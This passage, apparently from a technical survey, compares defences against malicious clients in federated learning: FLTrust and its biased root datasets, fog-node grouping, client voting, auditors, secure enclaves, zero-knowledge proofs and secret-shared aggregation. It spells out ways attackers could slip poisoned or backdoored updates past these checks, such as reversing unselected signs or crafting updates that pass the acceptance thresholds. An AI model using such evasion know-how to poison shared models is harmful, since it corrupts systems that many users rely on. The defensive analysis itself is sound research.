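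Privacy law may forbid hospitals from contributing patient records to a shared test set, and an auditor is one more party that must be trusted with private data. Each member also has more influence in a small group. Kairouz and colleagues point out that an attacker with a single client may be insignificant among phones but have an enormous effect among organisations. In a group of five hospitals, one dishonest member is 20% of the total, and it can adjust its attack from round to round because it takes part in nearly all of them.

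The two-worlds argument also applies to hospitals. If one hospital's updates differ greatly from the others', it may be a children's hospital among general ones, or it may be lying. The server can't distinguish these cases from the updates, but an auditor could check the patients' ages in the hospital's records.

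## Can a small server dataset stand in for the users' data?

Hospitals can agree to pool a few examples, but the operator of a phone keyboard has to get them elsewhere, for instance by asking employees to type them. Cao and colleagues consider this practical because FLTrust needs only about 100 examples.

A hundred examples are too few to train most models, but FLTrust only uses them to judge directions. Suppose the true gradient has length 1, and the gradient of a single example differs from it by a random error of length 10. Averaging 100 examples cuts the error to length 1, which leaves the server's gradient g₀ about 45 degrees from the true gradient. An honest client with 100 examples of its own has a gradient that is equally far off, but in a different direction. In a model with many parameters, two unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular, so the cosine between the client's gradient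 and g₀ is about 0.5. For a reversed gradient it is about −0.5, and for random noise it is close to 0. The server can therefore tell the three apart even though its own gradient is inaccurate.

A server that trained only on its own 100 examples would reuse them every round, so the error from that small sample would never average out. FLTrust averages the clients' updates, whose errors largely cancel. This is how it could reach 5% error on MNIST when training on those 100 examples alone gave 21%.

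Tripathi and colleagues object that acquiring labelled data for the server "undermines the privacy motivation of federation". *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026), which adopts FLTrust's root dataset, describes it as a separate seed dataset, not a collection of clients' private data. That answers the privacy objection if employees type the examples, but they may not type like users. Examples taken from users would match better, but federated learning is supposed to leave that data on the phone.

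The claim that an operator with representative data has no reason to federate is a weaker part of the objection, because 100 representative examples can't replace the clients' data for training. However, it is difficult to get even 100 examples that match the clients' data.

### How much data, and how biased

Cao and colleagues varied the size of the root dataset from 50 to 500 examples on unevenly divided MNIST. With 100 examples, FLTrust's error under attack was close to that of plain averaging without an attack, and larger root datasets reduced it only slightly.

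This test used only MNIST, which is an easy dataset to defend. *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) reports that with 20% of clients malicious, the trimmed mean lost less than 1% accuracy on MNIST but up to 50% on CIFAR-10.

MNIST also has only ten classes, all of similar size, so a random sample of 50 examples has only a 0.5% chance of missing a given digit. Smaller groups are much easier to miss. If a dialect makes up 1% of what users type, a random sample of 100 examples has a 37% chance of containing none of it, and a sample of 500 has a 0.7% chance. If the dialect makes up 0.1% of what they type, those chances are 90% and 61%.

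In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues drew the root dataset from the same pool as the clients' data, which a real server can't do. So they also tested biased root datasets, in which a fixed share of the 100 examples came from one class and the rest came evenly from the others. Each cell below gives FLTrust's error without an attack, and then its error under the worst of the four untargeted attacks, with a fifth of the clients malicious.

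| Share from one class | MNIST, even | MNIST, uneven | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | HAR | CH-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 4% / 4% | 5% / 6% | 11% / 14% | 18% / 20% | 4% / 5% | 10% / 13% |
| 20% | 4% / 5% | 5% / 7% | 11% / 14% | 18% / 20% | 4% / 5% | 10% / 14% |
| 40% | 4% / 8% | 6% / 8% | 12% / 16% | 18% / 27% | 6% / 6% | 11% / 14% |
| 60% | 5% / 89% | 8% / 13% | 15% / 90% | 21% / 68% | 6% / 9% | 13% / 89% |
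| 80% | 5% / 90% | 11% / 90% | 16% / 90% | 90% / 90% | 7% / 48% | 13% / 89% |
| 100% | 34% / 90% | 80% / 90% | 90% / 90% | 90% / 90% | 48% / 48% | 89% / 89% |

FLTrust tolerates a fair amount of bias in its root dataset. When 40% of the root examples came from one class, its worst error rose by at most seven percentage points. At 60%, it failed on four of the six datasets, and at 80% it failed on all of them.

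Bias in the server dataset defeats the protection against attacks well before it ruins the model's ordinary accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST with 60% bias, the error without an attack was 15%, four points above normal, but an attack raised it to 90%. An operator who checks accuracy when there is no attack could easily miss the problem.

*XFED* (2026) repeated the test on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, with 20% of clients malicious. Again, more bias lowered accuracy without an attack and made attacks more damaging.

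Both experiments changed only the class proportions. An operator can count the labels in its own dataset and even them out, but it's much harder to notice that employees write differently from users or use better cameras. Neither experiment measured the effect of such differences.

### Honest clients with no weight

A root dataset can also fail some users when nobody attacks. Suppose the server's gradient g₀ is (1, 0), 99 clients send (1, 0), and one honest client with unusual data sends (0, 7). That client's update is perpendicular to g₀, so its trust score is 0 and FLTrust returns (1, 0). Plain averaging would return (0.99, 0.07), which moves the second parameter slightly towards a value that fits the unusual client's data. Under FLTrust, the second parameter does not move while the second component of g₀ is zero.

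Even a representative root dataset can help only a little. If one of its 100 examples resembles the unusual client's data, g₀ becomes (0.99, 0.07). The unusual client now gets a trust score of 0.07, while the others get nearly 1. FLTrust also shortens that client's update from 7 to about 1. As a result, the second parameter moves only about a hundredth as far as it would with averaging.

The operator may never find out that the model performs badly for these users, because a test dataset with few or no such examples can't reveal the problem.

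Something similar happened in *FL-OA*'s experiments, where an outside organisation compares updates with a root dataset. With CIFAR-10 divided very unevenly among 100 honest devices, the check removed some devices whose updates differed from most others. *FL-OA* says this improved the model's accuracy, but its table gives 79.5% with the check and 79.6% with plain averaging. The paper doesn't report how well the model worked for the removed devices.

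### FLTrust against newer attacks

Results from different papers can be hard to compare. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers usually evaluate defences in isolation, against only a few attacks and with inconsistent settings.

*FL-OA* includes one of the more demanding tests of FLTrust. It trains ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 100 devices, half of them malicious, and draws 20 of the 100 at random in each round. The malicious devices send random noise in the first attack, change only selected parameters in the second (Neurotoxin), and reverse the signs of half the entries in their updates in the third. The table gives the final accuracy.

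| Attack | Krum, similar data | FLTrust, similar data | Krum, different data | FLTrust, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 81.5% | 74.8% | 74.0% |
| Random noise | 46.9% | 49.9% | 37.8% | 34.4% |
| Neurotoxin | 68.1% | 73.2% | 59.8% | 64.0% |
| Half the signs reversed | 63.4% | 67.5% | 57.9% | 59.8% |

FLTrust beat Krum in five of the six comparisons under attack, but never by more than about five points. That is a small advantage for a method that is supposed to work when half or more of the clients are malicious, a case in which Krum has no guarantee.

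For the columns with different data, the experimenters created the root dataset as if it belonged to one more device, so it was as lopsided as the devices' own data. Of its 382 images, 79% came from a single class. Differences between devices and the biased root dataset could each explain part of the drop in accuracy, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

FLTrust still reached 74.0% accuracy without an attack, whereas in the experiments by Cao and colleagues an 80% bias reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10%. The larger root dataset may have helped, since it had about 80 images from the other nine classes, compared with 20 in the earlier experiment.

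The result for random noise is harder to explain. In a model with more than ten million parameters, a random vector centred on zero typically has a cosine of about 0.0003 with g₀, so FLTrust should give it almost no weight unless honest updates are also almost perpendicular to g₀. FLTrust still lost 32 points under noise when the clients and the server had similar data. AlignIns, a defence that uses only the updates, reached 70.9% in the same test, although it did worse than FLTrust against the other two attacks. *FL-OA* doesn't explain why FLTrust did so badly, and since it proposes a competing method, another group should repeat the test.

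Zhang and colleagues describe Neurotoxin as a way to plant lasting backdoors. *FL-OA* measured only accuracy on ordinary images, so its Neurotoxin results don't show whether FLTrust would keep such a backdoor out.

### A trusted dataset for each group

Rassou and Gonzalez (2026), in *FoggyTrust*, try to reduce the mismatch by using several root datasets. They give the example of a keyboard whose users in Wisconsin may write like each other but differently from users in Alabama. Their method, FoggyTrust, works as follows:

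1. The operator divides the clients into groups with similar data.
2. Each group has a fog node, an intermediate server with its own root dataset of 100 examples that resemble the group's data.
3. The fog node runs FLTrust on its clients' updates and sends the result to the central server.
4. The central server averages the results from all the fog nodes.

In the earlier example, the client that sent (0, 7) could belong to a group whose fog node has a g₀ of (0, 1). The client would then get a trust score of 1 instead of 0.

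Rassou and Gonzalez tested the method with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, split into ten groups of ten. They also tried replacing the average in the last step with SCAFFOLD, which corrects for clients or groups pulling the model in different directions. The table shows the accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | FLTrust | FoggyTrust, average | FoggyTrust, SCAFFOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 54.0% | 55.0% |
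| Label flipping | 52.8% | 50.0% | 51.4% |
| Designed to defeat Krum | 32.1% | 48.4% | 49.2% |
| Designed to defeat the trimmed mean | 32.6% | 51.7% | 52.3% |
| Backdoor with enlarged updates | 50.4% | 52.1% | 55.6% |

The paper reports a relative improvement of over 50% under the attacks on Krum and the trimmed mean. With plain averaging at the central server, accuracy rose by 16 and 19 percentage points.

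The gain also depends on an unusually weak result for FLTrust. Cao and colleagues reported 80% to 82% accuracy for FLTrust under the same two attacks on CIFAR-10. Rassou and Gonzalez built on the official code but could not reproduce this, and they suspect that the original experiment used an undisclosed starting model or extra data preparation. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, their results were close to the original ones, and FoggyTrust had no consistent advantage.

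FoggyTrust also used more trusted data, 1,000 examples in total compared with FLTrust's 100. When Rassou and Gonzalez divided 100 examples among the ten fog nodes, FoggyTrust's accuracy on MNIST without an attack fell from 96.3% to 78.8%, below FLTrust's 95.2%. They did not test FLTrust with 1,000 examples, so part of FoggyTrust's gain on CIFAR-10 may come from the additional data.

Rassou and Gonzalez suggest that a group of ten clients is more vulnerable to label flipping than a group of 100, because a few updates computed from wrong labels can have a large effect if they get high trust scores.

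The fog nodes must also be trustworthy, because the central server doesn't check their results. With plain averaging, an attacker who controls one fog node can move the model anywhere.

The approach relies on clients in the same group having similar data. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, half of each client's images came from one class, and the experimenters grouped clients by that class. They gave each fog node a root dataset with the same mix of classes as its clients. A real operator can't see the clients' data and would have to group clients by something else, such as location.

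Rassou and Gonzalez tried this with Snapshot Safari, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. They formed three groups of ten clients, one each for the Karoo semi-desert and Kruger savanna in South Africa and the Serengeti grassland in Tanzania. Under the attack on the trimmed mean, FLTrust's accuracy fell from 63.8% to 43.0%, while FoggyTrust's fell from 64.6% to 60.3%.

Plain averaging did better than both, with and without an attack. Rassou and Gonzalez suggest that photographs from the same region still vary too much with weather, time of day and camera position. They trained for only 200 rounds, so the ranking might change with longer training. But location alone clearly didn't make the groups as uniform as the artificial ones.

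### Synthetic and public examples

An operator that can't collect suitable examples could try to generate them. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a server that saves the shared model after each of the first rounds of training. The server then uses pairs of saved models to search for artificial examples that would have much the same effect on training as the clients' real data. This technique, dataset condensation, doesn't require the server to see any client's data.

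However, the saved models already reflect whatever malicious clients did in those rounds. Suppose the model has one parameter, x, which starts at 4, and the server wants one artificial example, v, with the loss (x − v)²/2. If honest training moves the model to 3 with a step size of 0.5, the server will set v to 2. If attackers slow the model so that it reaches only 3.5, the server will set v to 3. It would then judge later updates against an example that the attackers had influenced. To avoid this, the server needs another defence for the first rounds that works without trusted data.

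Condensation can also miss rare users. The saved models come from aggregated updates, so a group that hardly affected the shared model will hardly affect the artificial examples either.

Public datasets and generative models avoid this circularity because their examples don't depend on the clients. But the examples may not resemble the clients' data, and a generative model can only produce the kinds of examples it has learned from. Cao and colleagues also warn that data from the internet may be poisoned, and that FLTrust may not withstand a poisoned root dataset. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* suggests using existing data-cleaning techniques. These can remove wrong labels, but the cleaned dataset may still not represent the clients' data.

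Someone therefore has to confirm that the root dataset matches the clients' data, and the server is badly placed to do it. It could estimate the clients' mix of classes from their updates and adjust its root dataset accordingly. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) tested such inference as a privacy attack on a model that recognises sketches. The attacker's estimate, made from the combined update of ten clients with 56 sketches, accounted for 75% of the labels, whereas assuming equal numbers of all ten classes would have accounted for 80%. The estimate correctly left out the two classes that no client had. The clients in this test had unusually difficult sketches, so the method might do better on ordinary ones, but it would then also reveal more about private data.

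The server could also track how many clients get a trust score of zero. A high number would be a warning, but it could mean either that many clients are malicious or that the root dataset doesn't represent their data.

Cao and colleagues suggest dividing the root dataset into parts with different levels of trust. An operator could give more influence to examples from its own employees than to downloaded ones. That would limit the damage from poisoned downloads, but it could worsen the mismatch with users' data if the downloads resemble that data more closely than the employees' examples do.

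### Compared with having no server data

Even a flawed root dataset may be better than none. Ergisi and colleagues tested aggregation rules that use only the clients' updates, on CIFAR-10 with the classes divided very unevenly among ten clients, three of them malicious. Plain averaging reached 75% accuracy without an attack. Under the worst of five attacks, it fell to 10%, and the median, trimmed mean, geometric median, Krum and centred clipping fell to between 10% and 24%, even though the experimenters had first mixed each update with its nearest neighbours, which usually makes these rules more robust.

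Ergisi and colleagues' rule, PRODIGY, kept at least 61% in the same setting. A root dataset is therefore not the only way to handle clients with different data. But PRODIGY needs the number of malicious clients as an input and an honest majority, while FLTrust requires neither.

The evidence favours a small server dataset when attackers may outnumber honest clients and the operator already knows what the data should look like. Digit recognition, for example, has only ten classes, and paid workers can write or label examples of all of them. The objection is stronger when the model has to learn things from users that the operator doesn't know. Employees can write plenty of ordinary sentences for a keyboard model, but those sentences won't include slang the employees have never seen.

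## Can the check be moved to where the data is?

A test that ran on users' phones could use the slang there that employees have never seen. The server would no longer need representative data of its own, but it would have to trust whoever runs the test. Researchers have proposed having other clients or an outside auditor run it, or running it in a protected area of a processor or through a cryptographic protocol that works on hidden numbers.

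### Clients as judges

Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, ask clients to test each new model on their own data and vote on whether to keep it. Their aim is to detect backdoors. A round works like this:

1. The server combines the clients' updates into a new model. It can use secure aggregation, because nobody has to see the individual updates.
2. It sends the new model and about 20 earlier ones to ten randomly chosen clients.
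3. Each of these judges runs the models on its own data and calculates how the error rate for each class changed from one model to the next.
4. A judge votes against the new model if the latest change is unusual compared with the earlier ones.
5. If at least q judges vote against the model, the server discards it and goes back to the previous one.

The test relies on backdoors having side effects. If an attacker teaches the model to label cars with striped backgrounds as birds, the model will probably misclassify some other images too. The attacker can prevent these errors on its own images but doesn't know which images the judges have.

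Andreina and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and on a dataset of handwritten characters with 3,550 clients. With q = 5, the judges caught every backdoor and rejected at most 3% of clean models. A server that ran the test alone, on a small dataset, also caught every backdoor but rejected 11% to 19% of clean models on CIFAR-10. When the attacker first made sure the backdoor passed the test on the attacker's own data, the judges missed at most 11% of attempts.

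Detection depends heavily on the number of earlier models. With 10 instead of 20, the judges missed every attack on the handwritten characters, and with 30 they missed up to 60% of attacks on CIFAR-10. A real operator would have to choose this number without knowing what the attack looks like.

Judges can also lie, or make honest mistakes because they have few examples of the affected class. Andreina and colleagues calculate that if half the honest judges miss a backdoor, ten judges can include at most three liars. Even that limit is optimistic, because three liars can cast three votes against a clean model, so the number of votes needed to reject a model, q, must be at least 4. If half of the seven honest judges miss a backdoor, it gets only 3.5 votes against it on average. If a tenth of a large population is malicious, about one round in 14 will have three or more malicious judges, and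 an attacker may need only one round to plant a backdoor. The experiments had a single attacker, so they don't show how well the vote works when judges lie.

A rejection also discards the whole round, as with any test of the combined update. If each round has ten contributors and a tenth of the population is malicious, attackers could force a rejection in about 65% of rounds.

Each judge has to download about 200 MB of earlier models, or 20 MB with compression. Frequent participants can download only the models they have missed, but a typical phone takes part once and would need all of them.

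Reviewing updates one by one would let the server keep the good ones. In *FedReview* (2024), randomly chosen clients rank the updates, and the server removes those that the majority ranks worst. However, the reviewers see other clients' updates, which may reveal private information. *SLVR* (2025) avoids this with multi-party computation, in which several computers calculate together on data that none of them can read. They measure how each update changes the model's accuracy on other clients' data and flag updates that are much longer than the median.

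### An outside auditor

*FL-OA* gives the root dataset to a separate organisation, an idea it takes from FL-Auditor, a design published in 2024. Each round has five steps:

1. The server sends the model to the selected clients and to the auditor.
2. The clients train on their own data, and the auditor trains on the root dataset.
3. The server forwards the clients' updates to the auditor.
4. The auditor scores and rescales each update as in FLTrust.
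5. The server computes the weighted average.

Using an auditor helps only if the auditor has better data than the server could get. A health agency might have suitable patient records, but a contractor for a keyboard company would have the same trouble finding users' slang as the company.

*FL-OA* tries to reduce the effect of mismatched data by making honest updates more alike. Each client takes a trial step in a direction that increases the loss, computes a second gradient there and mixes it with the ordinary one. This is meant to steer training towards flat regions of the loss, where clients' models differ less. A correction term also pulls each client's model back towards the shared one and compensates for the client's drift in earlier rounds.

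Distances between vectors also become harder to tell apart as the number of entries grows, which is a problem for large models. The auditor therefore compares only 30% of the entries in each update. It selects entries that are large or whose size differs most from the median size across clients.

The changes to training matter much more than the selection of entries, adding 9 to 13 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 with half the clients malicious. Selecting entries added an average of 2.7 points with ResNet-18 but only 1.0 with the larger ResNet-50, although the method is supposed to help with large models. Much of the benefit also has little to do with defence, since FL-OA reached 55.5% on CIFAR-100 and FLTrust 38.1% with no attackers and similar data on all devices.

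The selection also creates a loophole. Because the selection depends on the size of each entry but not its sign, an attacker can take an honest update, leave the selected 30% alone and reverse the signs of the rest. The auditor will select the same entries and give the altered update the same trust score as the honest one. One attack in the experiments reversed half the signs, but *FL-OA* doesn't describe any attack that used the selection rule in this way.

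A further experiment on CIFAR-10 gave each device images from only two classes. When 30% of devices sent random noise, accuracy was about 26% if the auditor also had only two classes and 47% if it had all ten. When the devices' data differed less, accuracy was 73%. Even without an attack, accuracy stayed below 60% when each device had two classes.

Forwarding the updates nearly doubles the length of a round, from 4.1 minutes with FLTrust to 7.5. The auditor also sees every update, and could secretly favour malicious clients. *FL-OA* suggests averaging the scores of several auditors. That would reduce a dishonest auditor's influence, but if one auditor gives a false update a score of 1 and another gives it 0, the update still gets 0.5. With three auditors, the median would let two honest ones overrule a dishonest third.

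### A reference update for each client

Clients with unusual data do badly when the server compares everyone with the same reference. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Data Distribution*, Prakash, Hashemi and colleagues (2020) give each client its own reference instead. Their method, DiverseFL, uses a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't see inside. Clients can check which program the enclave is running before they send it anything.

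1. Before training, each client encrypts a random sample of 1% to 3% of its data and sends it to an enclave on the server.
2. In each round, the client trains on its own data and sends its update to the enclave.
3. The enclave computes a guiding update from that client's sample.
4. It accepts the client's update if the inner product of the two is positive and the client's update is between half and twice as long as the guiding update.
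5. It averages the accepted updates and releases only the result.

In the earlier example, FLTrust gave no weight to an honest client's update of (0, 7) because the server's own gradient was (1, 0). In DiverseFL, a sample of that client's data would give a guiding update close to (0, 7), so the enclave would accept the client's update. This check doesn't depend on what the other clients send, so honest clients don't have to be a majority.

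In the experiments, 23 clients each held a different part of a dataset sorted by class. With five clients sending random noise, DiverseFL reached 80.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.0% for a server that knew which clients were faulty. With 17 faulty clients, both reached 28.5%. Removing the faulty updates couldn't raise accuracy any further, because the six remaining clients had images from only a few of the ten classes.

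The enclave's work is manageable. When Prakash and colleagues tested an enclave with 128 MB of memory, using Raspberry Pi 3 computers as clients and 3% samples, it could keep up with 38 to 105 clients, depending on the model and dataset. Newer processors offer far more protected memory. Phones are less suited to this approach, because a phone that takes part only once would have to hand over private examples for a single check. Clients' examples also leave the device, though only the enclave can read them, and clients have to trust the processor's manufacturer.

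A client can defeat the check by swapping the labels in both its sample and its training data, because its update will then agree with the guiding update. Prakash and colleagues suggest that experts could inspect the samples before training, for example at the US National Institutes of Health if the clients are hospitals. Since this would expose private data to the experts, the researchers also propose running a small pre-trained model inside the enclave to check the labels. Such a model might reject correct labels on unusual examples, which DiverseFL is supposed to protect.

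A client with a clean sample can also cheat, because it knows the sample and the current model and can therefore compute its own guiding update exactly. If that update is (1, 0), the client can send (0.01, 1.99), which passes both tests although it is nearly perpendicular to the guiding update. A broken machine is very unlikely to do this, and the later version of the paper refers to faulty clients rather than malicious ones. Its main experiments used random noise, reversed signs and constant values, none of which exploits the thresholds.

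Protected hardware can also verify how clients train. *ExclaveFL* (2024) describes a system that records which program each client ran and a hash of its dataset. An auditor can detect whether a client altered the program or changed its data after training began, and can confirm that the data went through an agreed cleaning program. The auditor never sees the data, so false records that survive the cleaning go unnoticed.

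### Proving that an update is small

A zero-knowledge proof lets a client prove a statement about a hidden number without revealing anything else about it. In federated learning, the client can prove that its update is no longer than an agreed limit while secure aggregation keeps the update hidden.

In *RoFL* (2021), each client first sends a commitment to every entry of its update. A commitment hides the number but prevents the client from changing it later. The client then proves that the committed numbers satisfy the limit, and the server checks the proof and adds up the commitments. *Armadillo* (2025) builds similar proofs into another secure aggregation protocol.

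In the earliest example, a false value of −62 moved the average from 3 to −10. With a limit of 5, the attacker could send nothing lower than −5, and the average would be 1.4. That is much closer to 3, but the attacker's update still pulls the average in the wrong direction. Like FLTrust's rescaling, the limit helps mainly against oversized backdoor updates.

Even this simple guarantee requires a lot of computation and data transfer. For an update with 262,000 entries, the server needs 19 to 20 seconds per client to check the proof and combine the commitments. Each client has to upload 51 MB if the limit applies to each entry separately and 75 MB if it applies to the total length, which are 48 and 72 times the size of the plain update. Both server time and upload size grow in proportion to the number of entries. Without further optimisation, a ResNet-18 update would take about 14 minutes of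 server time and 3 GB of data per client.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) requires clients to scale their updates to a fixed length and prove that they did so, up to rounding. Every update then has the same length, as in FLTrust, but comparing their directions requires computing on the hidden entries. *ByzSFL* (2025) discusses using FLTrust's scores as weights in such systems, and notes that encryption complicates even a simple length limit.

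### Trust scores on hidden updates

Secret sharing lets people calculate with numbers that nobody can see. To share the number 7, a client can pick a random line that equals 7 at x = 0, such as 7 + 4x, and give three others the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Any two of them can work out the line and recover the 7, but one alone can't, provided the arithmetic wraps around as in secure aggregation.

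Suppose another client shares 5 in the same way with the line 5 + 2x, so the three receive 7, 9 and 11. If each adds its two shares, they get 18, 24 and 30, which lie on a line that starts at 12, the correct sum. If each multiplies its shares instead, they get 77, 135 and 209. These lie on a curve that starts at 35, the correct product, but finding the curve takes all three values. Each multiplication therefore raises the number of clients needed.

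Xia, Hofmeister and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning Without Privacy Compromises*, use this idea to run a version of FLTrust called ByITFL:

1. The server computes an update from its root dataset. The server and clients scale their updates to the same length and round the entries.
2. Each client splits its update into m pieces and sends shares of them to all the others.
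3. The clients check that the shares are consistent and that every update has the right length.
4. They compute the trust scores and the weighted sum on the shares.
5. The server collects the resulting shares, corrects any false ones with an error-correcting code, and recovers only the final sum.

FLTrust replaces negative cosines with zero, which additions and multiplications can't do exactly. ByITFL approximates this step with a polynomial, so an update that points the wrong way may get a small weight instead of none.

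The privacy guarantee doesn't depend on any limit on the attackers' computing power. It holds even if the server and up to t clients pool what they know, as long as the server follows the protocol. But it needs many clients. In *Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025), Xia and colleagues give the condition

n ≥ 2f + (τ + 2)(m + t − 1) + e + 1

where τ is the degree of the polynomial and e is the number of clients that may drop out. With f = 10, t = 10, e = 5, m = 1 and a polynomial of degree 6, ByITFL needs at least 106 clients. FLTrust can work when malicious clients are a majority, but ByITFL can't, because the clients carry out the calculation themselves.

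The data each client sends grows as dn³/m + n⁴, where d is the number of parameters, so doubling the number of clients at fixed m multiplies it by at least eight. *LoByITFL* (2024) says that no earlier scheme combined full privacy with a practical amount of communication. It reduces the amount sent with the help of a trusted third party, which takes part only once, before training, to hand out random numbers that turn multiplications into additions.

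Both schemes hide the updates from the server, but they still need a root dataset that represents the clients' data. An honest client that FLTrust would ignore still gets little or no weight in both.

### Hidden comparisons without a root dataset

Egger and Bitar (2025), in *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, take a different approach for clients with different data. Their protocol has no trusted data and compares the hidden updates with each other:

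1. The clients secret-share their updates and compute shares of the distance between every two.
2. The server recovers the distances and finds the n − f nearest neighbours of each update, counting the update itself.
3. It retrieves the sum of each such group, still masked by random numbers, without revealing to the clients who is in it.
4. It sends shares of the masked sums to the clients, who remove the masks and compute shares of the distances between the sums.
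5. The server uses these distances to run Krum or MultiKrum and recovers only the final result.

Mixing each update with its neighbours evens out some of the differences between honest clients. Egger and Bitar tested this on MNIST with 40 clients, ten of them malicious, and gave each client very different data. The table shows the highest accuracy reached during training, averaged over five runs. In the "fall of empires" attack, malicious clients send a vector that points in the opposite direction to the average of the honest updates.

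| Attack | Krum | Krum with mixing | MultiKrum | MultiKrum with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little is enough | 74.0% | 86.9% | 86.1% | 86.9% |
| Fall of empires | 23.5% | 52.2% | 45.5% | 60.0% |
| Reversed signs | 45.5% | 61.5% | 52.8% | 61.1% |
| Label flipping | 62.1% | 89.7% | 87.1% | 89.3% |

Mixing helped in every case, but two of the attacks still kept accuracy at or below about 61%. The highest accuracy is also a generous measure, because an operator under attack might not know when to stop training.

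The server learns all the distances, which could reveal which clients have similar data. The protocol requires n to be greater than both 3f and 2(z + f), where z is the number of clients that may collude to spy on others. In the MNIST experiment, the protocol could tolerate nine such clients. Unlike ByITFL, the protocol doesn't protect against a server that colludes with clients.

Each client's communication grows with dn², but Egger and Bitar made d very small by having all clients nudge the model in the same few random directions and share only how much their loss changes in each. They used this to fine-tune RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter language model, with 15 clients, three of them malicious. Each client shared five numbers per round. Before the protocol's overhead, that is 100,000 numbers over 20,000 rounds, far fewer than the 355 million in a single full gradient.

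### Privacy, cost and unusual clients

| Check | Who sees private information | Main cost | Honest clients with unusual data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client judges | The server sees votes but no individual updates | Old models for every judge, and whole rounds lost | Their updates count, but they may vote wrongly as judges |
| Outside auditor | The server and auditor see every update | Rounds take nearly twice as long | They may get no weight |
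| Enclave | Only the enclave sees samples and updates | One enclave for every few dozen clients | The enclave compares them with their own data |
| Length proof | Nobody sees individual updates | Uploads 48 to 72 times as large | The server accepts them if their updates are short enough |
| Hidden trust scores | Nobody sees individual updates | Communication grows with n³ or faster | They may get little or no weight |
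| Hidden distances | The server sees how far apart updates are | Communication grows with n² | Other clients' mixtures may leave them out |

DiverseFL handles unusual clients best because it relies on each client's own account of its data. A dishonest client can exploit this by inventing data. The auditor and the hidden trust scores rely on data from elsewhere, which makes invented data less useful but also disadvantages honest but unusual clients.

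Which methods are practical also depends on the number of clients. A factor of n² is 100 for ten hospitals but a million for 1,000 phones in a round. Experts could inspect a sample from each hospital, but nobody could inspect samples from every phone user. Client judges and length proofs don't require every phone to communicate with every other, but the judges look only for visible side effects, and the proofs don't check an update's direction.
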